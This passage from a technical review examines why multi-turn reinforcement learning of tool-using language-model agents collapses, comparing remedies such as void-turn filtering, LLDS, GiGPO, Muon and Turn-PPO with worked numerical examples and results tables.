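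In its results table, the paper describes these two filters as masking individual tokens, but in its training curves it describes them as filtering trajectories. If they masked tokens, the comparison with the void-turn filter is confounded, because that filter differed from them both in how it chose what to remove and in how much it removed. Masking whole trajectories by their lowest token probability would separate these effects.

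Stopping at the void turn prevents the model from writing further nonsense, but the score still reached only 26.1 (last row of the table). Most of the gain therefore seems to come from leaving the failed episode out of the update.

### What masking gives up

Because the filter removes every episode with a void turn, the model never receives a penalty for writing one. In an earlier online report on the same method, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe training without a format reward or a supervised start, so the model could learn to avoid void turns only indirectly, from successful episodes, which rarely contain them. Trainers who use the filter should log the share of episodes it removes, because training could look stable while that share stays high.

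The filter also discards more data as episodes get longer. If each turn has an independent 5% chance of being void, it removes 23% of five-turn episodes and 40% of ten-turn episodes.

A trainer can keep some of the information from masked episodes by including their rewards in the group's statistics. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) does this for research agents, although it uses "void" for episodes that fail only because they hit a token or turn limit. Suppose a group of eight has two successes and six void episodes. If the void rewards count toward the mean and standard deviation, each success gets an advantage of +1.73. If the trainer removes the void episodes first, the two successes have equal rewards and the group contributes nothing. Xue and colleagues describe their step both as masking the loss and as removing the trajectory from the batch before the GRPO update, so anyone reproducing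 the method needs to check which version the code uses.

A different compromise is to mask only part of a failed episode. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) has an optional filter that keeps every token the model wrote in successful episodes but only the highest-entropy tokens in failed ones. At a setting of 20%, it keeps 200 tokens from a failed episode of 1,000. This avoids penalizing many routine tokens from good early turns. But if tool output makes the model uncertain, the highest-entropy tokens may be in the drifting turns that SimpleTIR is mainly designed to exclude.

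The filter seems to help less on tasks outside maths. *T²PO* tested void-turn filtering on WebShop with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and reached a success rate of 76.2%. GiGPO, a GRPO variant that also compares actions taken from the same state, reached 73.8% without the filter, with a spread of 3 points over three seeds. *T²PO*'s own method reached 81.6%. All the runs started from a fine-tuned model and penalised bad formatting, which may have left few void turns to remove.

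*RTPO* (2026) criticises the void-turn rule as too closely tied to code execution and hard to transfer to web search. Defining a void turn for a search agent is easy, since the software can check for a query or an answer. It is less clear whether void turns also identify the harmful episodes in search, because an agent could drift badly while writing a valid query every turn.

### When the tool-call format breaks

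Tool calls can also start failing suddenly, without a long drift into nonsense. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (June 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B on 300 multi-turn questions from the BFCL function-calling benchmark. Both models use control tokens to mark the start and end of a tool call and the end of a message. In the Qwen2.5 run, the reward suddenly dropped, the KL divergence rose and stayed high, and the model began to confuse these tokens.

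The study sorts outputs into four states. A healthy tool call has matching markers and valid contents, and a healthy response is ordinary text with no tool markers. Polluted text is otherwise normal output that contains stray or incomplete markers. In the collapsed state, the model writes little more than the marker that opens a tool call followed by the one that ends the message. Polluted text became common before the collapse, so trainers can use it as a warning sign.

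The study calls this *structural collapse* and argues that the model keeps its ability to use tools. The best evidence comes from ACEBench, a second test with unfamiliar tools. The collapsed Qwen2.5 model scored zero with the call format from training but 24.8 with a different format, close to the untrained model's 26.0. This suggests that the damage was tied to particular markers. But every model scored zero on the multi-turn part of the test in the new format, so the result shows only that simpler tool use survived.

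SimpleTIR would not have had quite the same problem, because Xue and colleagues introduced tool results with a plain-text label. They avoided chat templates because special tokens are unfamiliar to a base model. Their filter and the June study therefore address overlapping but different failures.

### Supervised examples before or between RL steps

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce correct tool-use episodes, which directly teaches it where the markers belong. The June study tested supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning (RL), and also alternated the two, with RL rounds of 50, 100 and 150 steps for Qwen2.5.

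One alternating method fine-tuned the model on correct solutions to questions where every attempt had failed. These questions give GRPO no training signal because every attempt receives the same reward. A second method added analyses of the model's episodes, written by GPT-5 mini. Two other methods changed the RL batches themselves. One replaced one of eight attempts with a correct episode, and the other gave the model hints in two of the eight.

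The table gives average scores for the final checkpoints. The two ACEBench columns are for Qwen2.5.

| Method | BFCL, Qwen2.5 | BFCL, Qwen3 | ACEBench, training format | ACEBench, new format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.5 | 12.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| GRPO only | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 16.8 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, then RL | 17.3 | 0 | 6.5 | 0 |
| One correct episode per group | 1.5 | 0 | 23.2 | 25.8 |
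| Hints in two attempts | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Alternating, correct solutions | 20.0 | 23.3 | 21.6 | 8.8 |
| Alternating, solutions and analyses | 25.8 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

Alternating fine-tuning and RL worked best on BFCL for both models. Fine-tuning first was less reliable: RL then added only half a point to Qwen2.5 and made Qwen3 collapse. The study attributes the collapse to an empty reasoning block that appeared in Qwen3's RL prompts but not in its fine-tuning examples. Trainers should check that both stages use the same template before blaming the algorithm for a collapse like this.

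Despite the gains on BFCL, every method with a separate fine-tuning stage did much worse than the untrained model when the call format changed. This is probably acceptable for an agent that will only see one format, but not for a general-purpose agent.

Supervision may also narrow how a model solves problems. Xue and colleagues compared correct answers from their 32-billion-parameter model, SimpleTIR, with those from ReTool, which was first trained on supervised examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled the reasoning as containing error correction in 38.0% of SimpleTIR's answers and 25.8% of ReTool's. ReTool still scored higher on AIME24 (67.0 against 59.9), though it started from a model specialised in maths.

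The June study did not test void-turn filtering, so there is no direct comparison with its remedies. The filter would treat the collapsed output the study describes as a void turn and remove it from the update. But once almost every episode contains such a turn, filtering leaves almost nothing to train on. Supervised examples require correct solutions, but they can still show a correct call to a model that rarely produces a valid one on its own. Filtering takes fewer resources and makes more sense while most calls still work.

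### Gradient clipping and learning rate

Trainers can also limit the size of the update directly with *gradient clipping*, which rescales the whole gradient when its norm exceeds a maximum. With a maximum of 1, a gradient of norm 40 is divided by 40. If one token caused most of that norm, it still determines the direction of the update, and the useful signal from other tokens is divided by 40 too. Xue and colleagues list a maximum of 1 among their settings. If their unfiltered run also used it, clipping wasn't enough to prevent the collapse.

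The learning rate sets how far the weights move for a given gradient. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. They used AdamW, a standard optimiser that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. The table shows mean success near the end of 200 updates.

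| AdamW learning rate | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 10.5% | 34.5% |
| 0.000003 | 8.7% | 28.2% |
| 0.000005 | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| 0.00001 | 0% | 0% |

A tenfold increase in the learning rate reduced the success rate to zero. At 0.000003, GiGPO runs ended with success rates between 2.6% and 62.8%, so a single run could have made that learning rate look like the best choice or one of the worst. The KL penalty and ratio clip stayed fixed, and the limit on the learning rate might differ with other values of either.

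The June study on structural collapse reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that stable multi-turn training may need higher learning rates than RL normally uses. However, its improvements at 0.00001 came mainly from supervised fine-tuning, and its listed RL rate was 0.000001. Supervised fine-tuning has no importance ratio that can multiply the gradient by 100, so it plausibly tolerates larger steps. It makes sense to set separate learning rates when alternating supervised fine-tuning and RL.

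### The case for Muon

In October 2026, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, argued for replacing AdamW with Muon, an optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole. A matrix gradient can be written as $G=U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ contain directions and the diagonal of $\Sigma$ gives the strength of each one. Muon approximately replaces these strengths with equal values, using

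$$\Delta W=-\eta\,UV^\top,\qquad \lVert\Delta W x\rVert\le\eta\lVert x\rVert$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $x$ is any input to the layer. If the strengths are 100, 1 and 0.1, all three become 1. Multiplying the whole gradient by 100 doesn't change the step, so a spike can't enlarge it. In practice, Muon applies this to a running average of gradients, so a spike can still affect the direction for several updates. Equalising the strengths also amplifies weak directions, which may be mostly noise.

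The October experiments trained models with 2 and 4 billion parameters to fix bugs in software repositories. The full recipe with Muon had the highest training success, while success declined in several Adam configurations. But the recipe also changed how the trainer computed advantages and clipped ratios, and it added penalties for long responses and tool errors. The plots show selected runs, usually the longest available for each configuration, and measure success only on training tasks. These results support trying the recipe but don't show that long-horizon training needs Muon.

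The same group's July study on ALFWorld is a better test of the optimiser. With GiGPO and the 0.5-billion-parameter model, success near the end of training was 38.4% with AdamW and 65.6% with Muon at its higher learning rate. But Muon's steps were 3.53 times as large, and when Ruan and colleagues rescaled them to roughly AdamW's size, success fell to 25.5%. The rescaling also changed how the steps were distributed across layers, so it doesn't fully isolate the effect of step size.

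Muon seems to do better in that study because it tolerates larger steps than AdamW. Gradient norms were similar under both optimisers, so there is no sign that Muon prevents the spikes. In a comparison on a 3-billion-parameter model, raising AdamW's learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.000003 nearly closed the gap. Its success rate, averaged over the run, was then 85.3%, against 85.6% for Muon. It is therefore sensible to try a learning-rate sweep with several seeds before changing the optimiser.

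## Updates that make correct actions less likely

Xue and colleagues attribute the improbable tokens behind gradient spikes to unfamiliar tool output. *On GRPO Collapse in Search-R1* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the training updates. In their search agents, GRPO gradually lowered the probability of correct responses while the reward was still rising.

They call this *lazy likelihood displacement* (LLD). For a correct response $y^+$ to a question $x$, the relevant quantity is the change in log-probability after an update:

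$$\Delta=\ln\pi_{\text{after}}(y^+\mid x)-\ln\pi_{\text{before}}(y^+\mid x)$$

For an agent, the log-probability of a response is summed over only the tokens the model wrote, with tool output as context. LLD occurs when $\Delta$ is at or below a small constant, so it includes correct responses that barely gain probability as well as those that lose it. If the log-probability falls from −20 to −20.5, the response becomes 39% less likely.

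*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term in work on single-turn maths. The later study found that the effect was much stronger in search agents.

### How a failed episode can punish a good search

Suppose that two of eight attempts at the fragrance question succeed. One opens with a search for the singer, and the other answers from memory. The six failed attempts open with the same search, word for word, and find Britney Spears, but then answer "McComb" without the state. The total advantage on the search is

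$$1.73-6\times0.577\approx-1.73$$

The update therefore lowers the probability of the search, even though the search found the right person every time. If the second success had also started with that search, the eight advantages would have summed to zero and their effects on the search's probability would have cancelled.

If searching helps, such bad luck should average out over many groups. A steady decline needs a more systematic cause, and one possible cause is episode length. Deng, Li and colleagues average the loss over all the tokens in a group, so long failures outweigh short successes. In a group with two successes of 100 tokens each and six failures of 300 tokens each, the advantages summed over tokens are 346 for the successes and −1,039 for the failures.

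A penalty can also spread to similar text. In one example, two attempts at a question about the 2015 rugby league final used slightly different queries and retrieved almost the same passages. The first answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and scored 1, while the second answered "North Queensland" and scored 0. The penalty on the second query also affects the first, because the model represents the two similarly.

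### The two conditions in the theorem

The theorem describes this spread. It compares each token of a correct response with every token in the group's failed and successful responses:

$$\mathcal G=p^-\sum_{\text{failed}}\alpha\,\langle h,h'\rangle-p^+\sum_{\text{successful}}\alpha\,\langle h,h'\rangle$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the model's final hidden vectors just before the two tokens, and their inner product $\langle h,h'\rangle$ is large when the model represents the two contexts similarly. The weights $p^-$ and $p^+$ are the sizes of the negative and positive advantages, 0.58 and 1.73 in the example. As $\mathcal G$ grows, the correct response gains less probability or starts to lose it.

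The factor $\alpha$ is the inner product of two prediction errors. Each prediction error is the one-hot vector for the token that occurred minus the vector of the model's probabilities. If the same token has probability 0.9 in both responses, $\alpha$ is about $0.1\times0.1=0.01$. If its probability is 0.1 in the failed response and still 0.9 in the other, $\alpha$ is about $0.1\times0.9=0.09$.

A failed response therefore does the most damage when the model gives it a low probability and represents it much like the correct one. Penalising a wrong token can have the opposite effect when the correct response has a different token in the same context. If the correct token has probability 0.6 and the wrong one has 0.3, $\alpha$ is about −0.45, so the penalty makes the correct token more likely. This fits the maths results of Deng, Ren and colleagues, in which training without negative advantages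 gave most correct responses larger gains in probability but gave some smaller gains, and lowered average performance by 1.3%.

The proof makes several assumptions:

- Rewards are 0 or 1.
- Training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps.
- The importance ratio stays near 1, so clipping has no effect, and there is no KL penalty.
- The hidden vectors can move freely, as if the network could produce any vector it needed.

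The version for agents treats each turn as a separate response to everything before it. The theorem also gives no threshold above which a correct response must lose probability.

The theorem cannot explain an exploding gradient, because its proof assumes that the importance ratio stays near 1, and the gradient can explode only when that ratio grows, as in the previous section. LLD may therefore explain how a run becomes fragile, while the mechanism Xue and colleagues describe explains the final spike.

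### Stagnation, decay and acceleration

Deng, Li and colleagues plot a run that failed in three phases.

| Phase | Probability of correct responses | Reward | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation, before about step 60 | Almost unchanged | Rises | Stable |
| Steady decay, steps 60–120 | Falls slowly | Still rises, but slowly | Stable |
| Acceleration, after step 120 | Falls sharply | Starts to fall | Surges |

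This acceleration has been called a "death spiral": lower probabilities make the failed responses more damaging, which lowers the probabilities further. In one plot, failed responses were consistently less probable than correct ones after step 80. Entropy rose slowly at first and then faster. Response length and the number of valid searches stayed steady until late in the run, so longer episodes don't explain the early rise in entropy.

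The decline in probability gave about sixty steps' warning in this run. However, measuring it on newly sampled responses mostly measures entropy again, since entropy is the average negative log-probability of what the model samples. Computing the log-probability of a saved set of successful episodes at every checkpoint is more informative.

A second experiment did track the same responses before and after an update. Deng, Li and colleagues took checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruct model, sampled eight attempts at each of the first 50 training questions, and discarded questions where every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. For each remaining question, they made one GRPO update, measured the average change in the log-probability of its correct responses, and restored the weights. Most declines were negligible at step 50, but at step 140 more than half of the questions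 showed a substantial drop.

By step 140, about 60% of failed episodes began with a correct first search, so training regularly penalised correct searches. However, each update in the experiment uses only one question. In ordinary training, successes on other questions could offset some of this effect.

### How LLDS limits the decline

LLDS, the remedy in the same study, adds a penalty when a protected response becomes less probable. For token $k$ in turn $t$ of response $i$, let $d_{i,t,k}=\ln\pi_{\text{old}}-\ln\pi_\theta$, which is positive if the token has lost probability. The penalty is

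$$L_{\text{LLDS}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t}\mathbf 1\Big[\sum_k d_{i,t,k}>0\Big]\sum_k\max(0,d_{i,t,k})$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in the protected responses. The indicator $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ acts as a gate, so a turn counts only if it has become less probable as a whole. Within such a turn, only the tokens that lost probability add to the penalty. Suppose one token loses 0.3 in log-probability and two others gain 0.1 each. The turn has lost 0.1 overall, so the gate opens and the penalty is 0.3 before division by $N$. If the other two tokens gain 0.2 each, the gate stays closed.

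The trainer multiplies the penalty by $\lambda$, usually 0.2, and adds it to the GRPO loss. The penalty applies to every response with an advantage of zero or more, including responses from groups where every attempt failed, so LLDS also discourages lowering the probability of those failed attempts.

The penalty is zero until the policy differs from the one that sampled the batch. Deng, Li and colleagues split each batch into two minibatches, so the penalty could not take effect until the second. By this formula, LLDS would do nothing in a trainer that makes only one update per batch.

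A variant called LLDS-MA puts less weight on the tokens of the final answer until the agent averages two valid searches per question. It is meant for models that otherwise settle into searching only once.

### What LLDS gained

The table gives average exact-match scores over seven question sets. The Qwen models were trained on a mix of Natural Questions (NQ), which mostly need one search, and HotpotQA, which needs several. The PPO scores and the Qwen GRPO scores come from Jin and colleagues.

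| Model | PPO | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS | GRPO with LLDS-MA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 0.303 | 0.312 | 0.360 | 0.440 |
| Qwen2.5-3B instruct | 0.325 | 0.336 | 0.441 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.431 | 0.350 | 0.480 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 0.385 | 0.396 | 0.483 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B base | – | 0.212 | 0.374 | 0.427 |

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, the version on the ICLR conference site, reports relative gains of 45.2% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 37.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The 37.1% matches the rise from 0.350 to 0.480. For the smaller model, the rise in the table is from 0.312 to 0.440, a gain of 41.0%. The reported 45.2% instead matches a gain over 0.303, the GRPO baseline from training on NQ alone. It also depends on LLDS-MA, since plain LLDS improved the smaller model by only 15.4%.

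The GRPO scores come from checkpoints saved before the runs collapsed, which favors the baseline. The LLDS runs also allowed one fewer turn during training. But they could continue for much longer, so the gains don't show whether LLDS helps the model learn more in the same number of steps.

The evidence on stability is stronger. GRPO collapsed within 300 steps on all four Qwen models, while the runs with LLDS stayed stable. The 3-billion-parameter instruct model collapsed around step 200 without the penalty and around step 220 with $\lambda$ at 0.01. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, it was still stable at step 500.

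The gate had a smaller effect. The 3-billion-parameter base model trained only on NQ scored 0.321 with no gate, 0.323 with one gate for the whole response and 0.332 with a gate per turn. On the mixed data, the instruct model scored 0.419 with the response gate and 0.441 with the turn gate.

These results show that keeping probabilities from falling can prevent collapse. They are weaker evidence about why the probabilities fall, because the penalty would counteract a decline from any cause, including a mismatch between the sampling and training software.

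### Why PPO might be steadier

Deng, Li and colleagues object that other explanations don't account for PPO's greater stability. They cite Jin and colleagues' results as evidence that PPO is more stable, and don't measure LLD under PPO.

Their own account may not explain it either. In the earlier fragrance example, PPO's advantages for the first query had the same 3:1 ratio between success and failure as GRPO's, so PPO also penalises a good first search when the attempt fails. The critic makes a difference only after the search results arrive. PPO also collapsed on several of the RAGEN puzzles, so a general explanation of collapse has to cover PPO. Repeating the one-update experiment with PPO would be a direct test.

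### An independent comparison

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested the LLD regulariser and SimpleTIR's void-turn filter on the same search tasks. They counted a run as collapsed if its reward came within 2% of its peak and later stayed below 80% of that peak for five steps. The table shows when runs collapsed.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B instruct |
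|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Step 58 of 205 | Step 292 of 410 | Step 40 of 205 |
| Void-turn filter | Step 65 of 205 | Step 310 of 410 | Step 54 of 205 |
| LLD regulariser | No collapse | No usable checkpoint | No collapse |
| CalibAdv | No collapse | No collapse | No collapse |

The filter only delayed collapse, which suggests that void turns are not the main problem in search. The regulariser worked on two models, but the smaller Qwen model never began to learn properly with it. Wu, Xie and colleagues think the regulariser restricted exploration too much. It also protects failed attempts in groups where every attempt failed, which might contribute, since a weak model has many such groups. Deng, Li and colleagues trained models of this size successfully, but with a different reward and retrieval setup.

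Wu, Xie and colleagues' method, CalibAdv, helps separate the possible causes. They estimated which searches in failed episodes were correct by checking whether the retrieved documents also appeared in successful attempts at the same question. By this measure, 43.97% of the penalised searches on Qwen2.5-7B were probably correct. Human reviewers judged 89% of a sample of such searches helpful.

They then added three changes to GRPO on that model. The first moves the tag that opens the model's reasoning into the prompt, which removes the tag from the loss. Every attempt starts with this tag, so it would otherwise receive both rewards and penalties. The second reduces the penalty on searches that were probably correct. The third scales up the positive advantages on the final answer turn until they balance the negative ones.

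| Training method | Average F1 | Nearly nonsensical outputs |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.15 | Training collapsed |
| Opening tag moved to the prompt | 52.63 | 7.37% |
| Smaller penalties on correct searches added | 56.25 | 6.66% |
| Balanced advantages on the answer turn added | 56.70 | 0% |

Reducing the penalties on good searches raised the F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) by 3.6 points but hardly affected the nonsense, which disappeared only after the third change. This suggests that those penalties were not the main cause of collapse, although the order of the changes could matter, because the first had already prevented outright collapse. Halving the penalty on every search, correct or not, gave an F1 score of 55.1, so much of the benefit may come from weaker penalties in general.

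Wu, Xie and colleagues conclude that negative advantages dominate training and push the policy away from coherent language. In their collapsing runs, the output became a mixture of letters and symbols, then repetitions, often of the opening reasoning tag. Entropy rose and then fell. The final outputs resemble the broken control tokens described in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*.

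### Separating LLD from the low-probability account

The two accounts overlap because LLD is worst when failed responses are improbable. An example from Deng, Li and colleagues fits both. Asked for the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham*, the model wrote a long stretch of nonsense, then managed to search, but still answered incorrectly.

A better test would compare two interventions from the same checkpoint. One would remove the penalties on correct searches but keep those on improbable tokens, and the other would do the reverse. If LLD is the main cause, the first intervention should stabilise training and stop the log-probability of saved successful episodes from falling.

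*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) provides some evidence against the view that collapse comes only from penalising improbable responses. Its method, LGPO, skips updates on responses to which the policy already assigns high probability. Training collapsed when LGPO allowed these updates for failed responses only, so penalising probable text can also be harmful. Discarding the same share of responses at random led to collapse within 100 steps, so the benefit didn't come just from making fewer updates. These results fit the idea that penalising well-formed failures is dangerous, but not the theorem's emphasis on improbable ones.

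Noise in the rewards could be another cause. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that the 2018 Wikipedia collection used in all these search studies lacks many documents that the questions require. Evidence was missing for 3,321 of the paper's 9,000 training questions. Of these, 866 still produced groups with both successes and failures, where success probably depended more on what the model remembered than on how well it searched. Repeating the LLD measurements with the missing documents added would show how much of the decline comes from this noise.

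### Beyond question answering

*ANCORA* (2026) extends the idea of LLD to self-play on reasoning tasks with checkable answers. It argues that a group of samples contains only a few of the many possible wrong answers, so GRPO concentrates its penalty on those few. With eight samples and 1,000 possible outputs, each sampled wrong answer gets a weight of 1/8, while an ideal update would give every wrong answer 1/1,000. Correct answers that share features with the sampled wrong ones then lose probability too.

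This extends the theory but doesn't test LLDS. Both sets of experiments with the regulariser used question answering over Wikipedia, and Deng, Li and colleagues leave other tools and agent tasks to future work.

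## Variance and credit assignment in long episodes

GRPO can penalise a good search because it assigns one reward to the whole episode. In longer episodes, more actions share that reward. The common claim that variance grows with episode length is true of the gradient estimate, but not of a success-or-failure reward.

### What grows with length

A reward of 0 or 1 has variance $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. This is at most 0.25, regardless of episode length, and can shrink as episodes get longer. In the earlier example where each turn succeeds 95% of the time, the variance falls from 0.24 at 10 turns to 0.07 at 50.

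When per-turn rewards are noisy, the variance of their sum grows with the number of turns. If each of $n$ turns adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the total has variance $n\sigma^2$. With $\sigma=0.1$, the standard deviation of the total rises from 0.32 at 10 turns to 0.71 at 50.

The gradient estimate also sums one term per action, even when there is only a single final reward. Suppose an agent makes $T$ independent choices between two equally likely options, A and B. The episode succeeds if the first choice is A, and the later choices have no effect. The average reward is 0.5, so the advantage $\hat A$ is +0.5 or −0.5. One episode gives the estimate

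$$g=\hat A\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t$$

where $s_t$ is the gradient of the log-probability of choice $t$. If a single logit sets the probability of A at every turn, $s_t$ is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The first choice always contributes $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, which is the true gradient. The other $T-1$ choices contribute zero on average, but each adds a variance of $0.25\times0.25=1/16$. Therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}(g)=\frac{T-1}{16}$$

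With 10 turns, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.75, three times the signal. With 50 turns, the standard deviation is 1.75, seven times the signal, and the trainer would have to average 49 episodes to make the noise as small as the signal. Dividing the sum by the episode's length doesn't help, because it shrinks the signal and the noise equally.

A language model's choices are not independent, but each $s_t$ still has mean zero given the text before it. Variance therefore still grows roughly linearly with length if the terms have similar sizes and the squared advantage is independent of them. Neither condition is guaranteed, which is why *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, rejects any universal multiplier based on length alone.

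*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the variance of the final return after a given action can grow exponentially with episode length. This can't happen with a reward of 0 or 1, because the possible size of the return would also have to grow with length.

*Agentic ESOpt* (2026) avoids the sum over actions by randomly perturbing the model's weights and crediting each perturbation with the outcome. On Sudoku puzzles, PPO and GRPO were competitive at short horizons, but this method did best at longer ones. However, it also has sampling noise. Doubling the number of perturbations raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success nearly eightfold but had no effect on a 9-billion-parameter model's.

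### One reward for many actions

In the example above, the final reward credits or blames later choices that have no effect. In the fragrance example, it credited a needless search in a successful episode and blamed a good search in a failed one. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two errors in long agent tasks.

These errors cancel over enough episodes if the useless actions are equally common in successes and failures. A batch with eight attempts per prompt is often too small for the errors to cancel. A better baseline for the whole episode doesn't solve the problem. *ECHO* (2026) shows that credit based only on total return must treat two episodes with the same return alike, even when their actions deserve different credit.

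*The Variance of Thought* (Li, 2026) estimates how many samples it takes to judge one decision. Suppose one option leads to success with a small probability $P$ and the other always fails. The difference in average reward is $P$, but the standard deviation of a single reward is about $\sqrt P$, so the number of samples needed grows as $1/P$. If $P$ is 7.7%, it takes about 13 samples for the standard deviation of the average to be as small as the difference.

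### Comparing actions from the same state

Sampling several continuations from every turn would show which actions help, but it would be very expensive. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, introduced GiGPO, which instead looks for states that already recur among the attempts at a task, such as the same web page or room. It compares the actions taken from each shared state and adds the result to the usual episode advantage:

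$$A(a_t)=A^E+\omega A^S(a_t)$$

$A^E$ is the episode's advantage, $A^S$ is the action's advantage among actions from the same state, and $\omega$ is 1 in the experiments. To compute $A^S$, GiGPO takes the action's discounted return and subtracts the average discounted return for that state. The discounted return multiplies a future reward by $\gamma$ for every step of delay.

In one WebShop example, an agent clicks the second item on a results page, goes back, clicks the first item and buys it successfully. Another agent clicks "next page" from the same results page and fails. With a discount of 0.9, the returns are $0.9^3\approx0.73$ for the second item, 0.9 for the first and 0 for "next page". Subtracting their mean gives advantages of +0.19, +0.36 and −0.54. This ranks the actions correctly, but the wrong click on the second item still gets a positive advantage because the agent recovered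 from it.

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with a group size of eight and three random seeds. The table gives average success rates, and its GiGPO results come from the version that divides by the standard deviation.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4% | 51.5% | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
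| GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% | 72.8% |

Without that division, GiGPO did slightly better on WebShop (67.4% and 75.2%) and about the same on ALFWorld. Removing either the episode or the state comparison clearly lowered performance.

GiGPO's gain over GRPO on WebShop depends heavily on the baseline. Huo and colleagues cite later results for the smaller model in which GRPO reached 71.4% and GiGPO 73.8%, which shrinks GiGPO's lead from 8.2 points to about 2.5. On ALFWorld, the lead is about 13 points in both sets of results.

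GiGPO adds little computation. Its extra steps took 0.54 seconds of an iteration lasting about 363 seconds, or 0.15%. (Feng and colleagues report less than 0.002%, apparently by writing the fraction as a percentage.)

GiGPO needs states to recur, and without any repeats it reduces to GRPO. On ALFWorld, more than 65% of state groups contained at least two actions, partly because weak agents wander in loops. A research agent that writes a new query each time may rarely return to exactly the same state. Matching states can also hide relevant differences, since the same web page is less promising with two turns left than with twenty.

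Larger groups should reduce the noise further. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a variance inversely proportional to group size, assuming that every action in a group comes from a different, independent episode. Loops break that assumption, as in the WebShop example, where two of the three actions come from the same episode and share its final reward.

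### What generalised advantage estimation changes

A critic can judge an action in a state that never recurs. *Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) combines the critic's predictions with the rewards that follow:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t,\qquad \hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\hat A_{t+1}$$

$V_t$ is the critic's prediction before action $t$, and $\delta_t$ measures how much better things went than the critic predicted. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how much later values of $\delta$ affect the credit for action $t$.

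In the fragrance example, the critic's prediction rose from 0.25 to 0.70 once the search had found the singer. If the agent answers next, the first search gets these advantages with $\gamma=1$:

| $\lambda$ | Correct final answer | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | +0.72 | −0.18 |
| 0.5 | +0.60 | +0.10 |
| 0 | +0.45 | +0.45 |

With $\lambda=1$, the agent still receives a penalty for a good search when the answer is wrong. With $\lambda=0$, the search gets the same credit whether the answer is right or wrong, but that credit depends entirely on the critic. If the critic wrongly predicts 0.10 after the search, the advantage becomes −0.15 in both cases. Lower values of $\lambda$ therefore reduce noise from later actions but make the advantage more sensitive to the critic's errors.

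### Turn-PPO

*Turn-PPO*, released in December 2025, first tried to repair GRPO without a critic. The tests used Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning enabled on WebShop, where crashes were most frequent:

- To test whether the cause was entropy collapse, driven by large swings in the advantages, the researchers stopped dividing by the reward's standard deviation. This didn't help.
- Removing the KL penalty had little effect and didn't prevent the crash.
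- Using more questions with fewer attempts at each, and the same total number of episodes, delayed the crash but didn't prevent it.

The paper concludes that GRPO fails because it gives every turn the same advantage and because its estimates are too noisy. That is a reasonable inference, but the tests don't isolate either cause or rule out entropy collapse. As further evidence against entropy collapse, the paper plots the standard deviation of the reward, which is a poor substitute for entropy.

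The paper then compared GRPO with ordinary PPO and Turn-PPO, a version that works on whole turns. Its state is the history up to the latest tool reply, and its action is the model's whole response. The critic makes one prediction at the end of each tool reply, and every token in the response gets the same advantage. The paper argues that this makes the critic's job easier, because in token-level PPO one step may add a single token to the state and the next may add a long block of tool output.

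Turn-level steps also make it practical to set $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ below 1. A discount of $\gamma=0.99$ leaves 90% of a reward after ten turns, but only 0.004% after 1,000 tokens. The paper therefore keeps both at 1 for token-level PPO and recommends $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.9$ for Turn-PPO.

The table gives average rewards, which are on different scales for the two tasks.

| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
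|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | Crash | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Crash | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Crash | 2.90 | 3.74 |

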